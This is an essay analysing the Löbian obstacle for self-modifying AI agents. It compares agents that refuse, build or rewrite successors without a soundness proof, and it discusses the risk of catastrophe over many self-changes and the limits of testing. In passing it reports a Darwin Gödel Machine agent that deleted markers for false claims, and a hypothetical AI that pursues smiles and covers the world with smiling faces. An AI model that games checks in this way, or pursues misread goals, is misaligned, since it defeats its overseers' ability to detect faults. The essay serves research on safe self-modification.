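In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had much more access to private information this time, but outsiders can check only part of its reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from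 other developers.

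## Performance failure or unmet demand: the argument examined

Proof checkers, self-rewriting programs and AI companies all operate without a proof of their own soundness, but the parent agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model cannot. It leaves its two registers alone and scores 0, when a faster successor would have found the right numbers and scored 20. Something besides the missing proof must contribute to this apparent performance failure, because everyone who reasons in the same theory lacks that proof, and most of them keep working.

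### The argument in premises

Let T be a consistent theory that includes PA and whose axioms a machine can list. The argument for a performance failure runs as follows:

1. T does not prove its own soundness schema.
2. Without the schema, an agent that reasons in T cannot prove that it is safe to build a successor that acts on proofs in T.
3. The agent performs an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
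4. So the agent never builds such a successor. It works alone or builds one that reasons in a weaker theory.
5. Some of the successors it refuses would have been safe and would have achieved more.
6. So the agent achieves less than it could.

Löb's theorem guarantees that T does not prove the schema, and no designer can change that. The parent does need the schema if its successor acts by itself on proofs in T, at least if "safe" has its ordinary meaning.

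The rule that the agent acts only on proofs is a different kind of premise, because it describes a line in a program that the designer could have written differently. For example, the program could permit the agent to build a successor once it has proved that the successor follows the agent's own criterion, including this permission. The agent can prove that by reading the successor's code. T's theorems are the same, and its soundness schema is still unprovable, but the agent now builds the successor.

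Whoever writes this permission into the program has to trust T, but they already trusted T when they let the agent act on its theorems. If T is unsound, the parent may do something harmful even without a successor.

The permission covers only successors that follow the same criterion. If the agent thinks of a better criterion, or tries to use another theory that people find just as trustworthy, the designer has to add a new permission. The agent can't work out for itself which further permissions would be safe.

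MIRI's researchers did not expect anyone to build an agent with the strict rule. In Muehlhauser's (2013) interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein called the agent a toy model and said that any practical AI would have to reason with probabilities. Fallenstein still thought the problem relevant, partly because similar self-referential arguments also cause trouble for simple ways of reasoning about probabilities.

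### Four agents

We can compare agents that all lack the proof to find out what effect its absence has. Each agent has the same task with the two registers, loses 1000 points for a wrong pair, and can't solve the problem alone.

| Agent | What happens | Does the missing proof cause a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a proof of safety | Refuses a sound successor and scores 0 | Yes, because of its criterion of action |
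| Acts without the proof and has a sound successor | Scores 20 | No, there is no loss |
| Acts without the proof and has an unsound successor | Loses 1000 | No, the successor's bad theory does |
| Rewrites whatever it cannot endorse | Gradually loses its ability to prove things | Yes, because of its rule for editing itself |

The agent that requires a proof does worse than the one that builds the same successor without one. Both reason in T, and neither can prove that T is sound. They differ only in their criteria, so the loss of 20 points depends on the criterion as well as the missing proof. The ferry captain was in the same position when the inspector was ill, except that the agents can never obtain the missing proof.

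The only problem for the agent with the sound successor is an unmet demand for proof. It can't show that its successor's theorems are true if someone asks, but the registers contain the right numbers.

Suppose a mistyped axiom has made the unsound successor's theory inconsistent. The successor proves that 3 and 5 are a correct pair, writes them, and loses 1000 points. An agent following the strict rule, which requires a proof, would have avoided this loss by refusing the successor. But it would also have refused the sound successor, so its refusal doesn't distinguish good successors from bad ones.

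Whether refusing everything is a good policy depends on how many successors are unsound. If a successor has a 99.9% chance of being sound, and an unsound one always writes a wrong pair, building it gains 0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 1000, or about 19 points on average. If the chance is only 95%, building it loses 31 points on average, and the agent should leave the registers alone.

The parent can improve these odds by comparing the successor's list of axioms with its own, which would have revealed the mistyped one. Löb's theorem does not prevent the parent from proving that the two lists match. An agent that skips this check and builds the bad successor has been careless. So a missing proof can matter a great deal when the proof is available and looking for it would have exposed a fault, but a proof of the soundness schema is not of this kind.

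The agent that rewrites itself does the most damage, without building a separate machine. Suppose it starts with PA+7 and replaces any theory it cannot prove sound with the strongest one it can. It comes down one level at a time, as the chain of successors did, until it reaches PA. PA can prove the soundness of any finite set of its own axioms, so the agent next cuts itself down to one of those sets. Every replacement was provably sound, but the agent has thrown away theories that had nothing wrong with them. A cruder version, which deleted any rule it couldn't justify without using that rule, would delete modus ponens and end up like Yudkowsky's rock.

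Again, the designer can prevent the damage without supplying the proof, because the agent loses nothing if it keeps its theory until it finds a fault in it.

### Whether a proof of soundness would help

We usually test for a performance failure by supplying the missing proof and seeing whether the agent does better. We can't do this for a consistent T. If an agent did find a proof of every sentence in its soundness schema, then by Löb's theorem its theory would prove every sentence. It could then prove that 2 and 6 are a correct pair, and that 3 and 5 are too. Finding those soundness proofs would be a reason to switch the agent off, because they would permit it to lose 1000 points as well as to build its successor.

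Among theories that meet the conditions of Löb's theorem, only the inconsistent ones prove their whole soundness schema. A self-proof is therefore more informative than a witness's claim to be honest, which honest and dishonest witnesses would both make. Suppose we think there is a 1% chance that some such theory is inconsistent. If we find a self-proof, the chance rises to 100%. If we search and find none, it falls to about 0.5%, assuming the search would have succeeded for half of all inconsistent theories.

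A proof of consistency in a theory that escapes Löb's theorem, such as Whittle's, doesn't help either, because an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency.

A proof in another theory can be more useful, especially if the attempt to find it might have failed. Harrison's attempt to verify HOL Light could have exposed a mistake in the kernel but didn't, which is some evidence that the kernel is correct. People have long used PA without finding a contradiction, which is evidence that it is consistent for the same reason.

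So an agent would do better to use a criterion that lets it rely on the kind of evidence people have for PA than to wait for a proof of its own soundness.

### What human reasoning shows

In footnotes to their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff allowed that a difficulty that applies to humans as well as to the agent may be a sign that we are asking for too much. No mathematician who reasons only in PA can prove PA's soundness schema, yet mathematicians still trust their colleagues' theorems and their own earlier work.

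Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, raised a similar objection. He doubted that an AI would need to prove its changes safe, or would be able to. People predict their own and one another's behaviour with some success, and they don't seem to run into Löb's theorem. He wanted a concrete example in which the obstacle would cause trouble, and said his experience of AI and program verification suggested it wouldn't. Despite the general limits on what programs can determine about other programs, programmers can verify complicated systems because they choose designs that are easy to reason about.

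The point about verification doesn't address the obstacle, which remains even though the parent understands its successor's design perfectly. The point about people is better because it shows that a reasoner can rely on its own later conclusions without a soundness proof, as we should expect if the strict criterion is optional.

Paul Christiano accepted part of this in a reply to Steinhardt under Muehlhauser's 2013 post *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. He agreed that we don't need to prove things about the algorithms in question, and would be happy with justified beliefs reached in any way, including induction. But he thought nobody yet understood a formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". If people can reason like this, some framework presumably describes how they do it.

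Christiano's reply moves the problem from the agent to its designers. The agent may do perfectly well without a proof, but designers who can't describe how an agent should trust itself may not know how to build one that does so reliably. Yudkowsky makes a comparable point about chess in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Someone who couldn't describe how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power would be confused about chess and have no hope of building a real chess program like Deep Blue, though knowing how to do so is far from enough to build one. He adds that we can't be certain that self-modifying AI is like chess in this respect.

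Demski and Garrabrant have given a similar reason for studying embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about. They regard the puzzles as gaps in our understanding, which researchers should fill so that they can be confident in future systems and depend less on trial and error. This is a reasonable motive for research, but it neither depends on the prediction that a machine will get stuck on Löb's theorem nor provides evidence for it.

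Fallenstein replied differently to Steinhardt, arguing that people have never done anything like what a self-improving AI would do. In the comments on *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, Fallenstein asked him to imagine an emulation of his own brain that tried to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping his values. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would either lose those values or give up, because ordinary human reasoning could not make it confident enough in each change.

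Muehlhauser offered his own life as an example of how little people change. He went from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which changed how he dealt with evidence and argument, but as far as anyone knows his brain kept using the same learning algorithms. If so, people's success at trusting themselves doesn't show what happens when a mind rewrites its own learning algorithms.

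### A billion changes

The argument from many changes is the best reason to think that a shortage of proofs could do real harm. If each change has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, then the probability of at least one catastrophe in N changes is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

An error rate of one in a million sounds very low, but it is not nearly low enough for a billion changes:

| Number of changes | Risk of catastrophe if p is 10⁻⁶ | Risk of catastrophe if p is 10⁻¹² |
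|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000,000 | Practically 100% | 0.1% |

In the bottom row, an agent with the higher error rate can expect about a thousand catastrophes and has less than a 1 in 10⁴³⁴ chance of avoiding them all. Fallenstein says that a 99% chance of success over billions of rewrites requires a risk below about one in 100 billion for each, which is sufficient for a billion rewrites. The only way Fallenstein knew to become that confident about situations nobody can simulate was to use formally verified proofs.

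The calculation is correct, but critics can question each of its three inputs. One is the number of dangerous changes. Steinhardt observed that ordinary learning programs modify themselves all the time, and most of those changes can't alter a program's goals. If an AI makes a billion changes but only a thousand of them could be catastrophic, an error rate of one in a million leaves a total risk of 0.1%.

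The argument also assumes that the risk stays the same with each change. If the risks of successive changes are instead 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on, the total risk never exceeds about 1.1%, even if the changes never stop. The risks might fall this way if each version of an AI were much better than the last at checking its work. But we would need a reason to expect such rapid improvement, and the checking would have to improve faster than the changes become harder to check.

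The remaining input is independence. Muehlhauser asked Fallenstein about Steinhardt's suggestion to use martingales, random processes whose expected next value equals their present value. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures the condition of an agent's goals, and 0 is a catastrophe from which no agent recovers. If no change lowers the number's expected value, an agent that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never reaching 0, however many changes it makes. This is because the number can't exceed 1, so its expected value can't exceed the probability that it is above 0.

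For example, a change might take the number from 0.99 to 1 with a probability of 99%, and to 0 otherwise. The agent then takes its whole risk at the start, because no later change can carry any risk if the number reaches 1. Any chance of a fall would lower the expected value, and the number can't rise above 1 to make up for it.

This proves that an agent can survive endless changes even though some are risky. It does not show how to measure the condition of an agent's goals, or how to find changes that keep the expected value from falling. Muehlhauser reports Fallenstein's answer that martingales allow slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but that the agent would still need extreme confidence in most of its changes. Steinhardt thought the new description was useful anyway, because it suggested a criterion under which an agent takes a risk only if it expects to learn something that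 will reduce its later risks.

Proofs also limit the total risk because they all rely on T being sound, so the risk that T is unsound counts once rather than once for each of a billion changes. Other errors still add up. Fallenstein mentions cosmic rays, which can upset a transistor, and proposes error correction to deal with them. If there is a 0.1% chance that T is unsound, and each change carries a further 10⁻¹² risk of a hardware fault, the total risk over a billion changes is about 0.2%.

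None of this requires the agent to prove that T is sound. The 0.1% is the designer's estimate of the risk in using T at all, and it would be the same if the agent were allowed to build successors that follow its own criterion. So the argument from many changes is a strong reason to check dangerous changes by proof, but it has much less bearing on whether an agent needs a proof that its method of checking is sound.

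The missing schema might still matter in one situation. A very long series of changes will probably include improvements to the theory or the criterion itself, which the designer could not foresee. Fallenstein wanted an AI to approve these for general reasons, without a list of permissions, but nobody has shown how to do that as reliably as a billion changes would require. An agent that refused such improvements would do worse than it could, though accepting them on weak grounds might make it do even worse.

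### What tests can guarantee

Testing each change is an obvious alternative to proof. Yudkowsky explained his doubts about testing to Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. A transcript appeared as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

Yudkowsky accepted statistical evidence. He said that if a thousand independent draws from the same barrel had all succeeded, he would trust the next draw to have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. But to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 10⁻¹², we need about three trillion independent tests without a failure. At one test per second, that would take about 95,000 years. A million machines in parallel could finish in about five weeks, so needing that many tests doesn't always make testing impractical.

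His main worry was that the draws might come from different barrels. A superintelligent AI would be in circumstances no earlier version had experienced, and might not behave well there even if it had done so in ten thousand simulations. His example was an AI that makes people smile. At first, it can do this only by making them happy, and its programmers see ten thousand happy people. Later it can produce smiling faces directly, and covers everything with them. Its goal has been the same all along, but the programmers misunderstood it.

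Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausible. Steinhardt said that the world changes constantly, so a system that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Amodei suggested that whether an AI is safe might be somewhat correlated with whether it works at all. If so, many dangerous designs would break down before they could do much harm.

Yudkowsky replied that this holds for beliefs but not for goals. An AI that expects things to fall upwards will soon notice its mistake, because "reality bites back". If something alters a tenth of its goals, the AI can't use the other nine tenths to detect the error, because no prediction has failed. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that deleted the markers for false claims is a small example, since only people who knew the markers' purpose could see the fault.

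The distinction is a good answer to Amodei, and it gives us a reason to distrust tests of goals in particular. But these cases go wrong because the programmers don't know the AI's goal, not because the soundness schema is missing. The AI that wants smiles could reason in a sound theory, prove correctly that its plan will produce smiles, and build a successor that does the same.

According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that reasons about the world with probabilities while something like theorem-proving protects the parts that control self-modification. Steinhardt was more inclined to handle complexity with statistical methods. They disagreed about how best to keep the error rate low, and either could be right whether or not an agent can prove its own soundness.

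### Agents that can edit themselves

Demski's view lies between these positions. In a discussion of the regress of justification, he argued that we don't need to know how we know something before we can know it. A mind is already some kind of machine, and by default it keeps running as before, so it doesn't lose its knowledge just because it can't justify it. He added that self-trust is still a serious problem, since an agent that wants to achieve anything over time has to cooperate with its later self. If the agent can also modify itself, he thought, it might lose knowledge that it can't justify.

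The same missing proof can be harmless to a person and harmful to a program that can edit its own code. A person can't stop using modus ponens just by deciding that they have no argument for it, because they can't reach the part of their brain that performs the inference. The program can delete the code that performs it.

But the danger to a self-editing agent comes from a rule that counts the lack of a justification as a reason to remove something, not from the ability to edit itself. The agent with the sound successor could also rewrite its code, and it kept its theory. An agent that changes itself only when it expects to do better has no such rule. It may have no argument for modus ponens and still keep it because it expects to do badly without it. But it needs reasonable expectations about what would happen after a change, and these depend on the reasoning it is examining.

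Demski thinks that probability largely solves this problem, provided we accept that an agent may be wrong about itself. Logical inductors achieve something like self-trust under that condition, though only with high probability and in the long run. That is enough for an agent that can recover from its mistakes, but Fallenstein's demand for extreme confidence is still somewhat persuasive where a single change could be fatal.

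### The comparison with Hume

Hume's problem divides into the same cases. Someone who eats bread and is nourished has an unmet demand for proof. Someone who refuses all food until they have proof that it will nourish them starves, like the agent that requires a proof, and a different criterion would save them. Someone who eats mouldy bread and falls ill suffers real harm, which looking at the bread might have prevented but a justification of induction would not. The Pyrrhonians, if they had managed to give up every belief they could not justify, would have resembled the agent that rewrites itself.

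Adding the Uniformity Principle as a premise is also like adding PA's soundness schema as an axiom, because someone who doubted the original inference will doubt the addition too.

The parallel fails for circular arguments. Hume's opponents can offer a circular argument for induction, but it proves too little, because people can offer one for the opposite rule too. For a theory like PA that meets Löb's conditions, the corresponding argument is available only if the theory is inconsistent.

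Hume's doubt is also more general than Yudkowsky's doubt about testing. Hume asks why a thousand successful draws from a barrel should be evidence about the next one, even if the barrel has not changed. No further observation can answer him, and taking his question seriously would not change what an engineer does. Yudkowsky accepts that the draws are evidence, but asks whether the next one comes from the same barrel. An engineer can investigate which test conditions will no longer hold once the AI is in use, and can delay using it until there is an answer.
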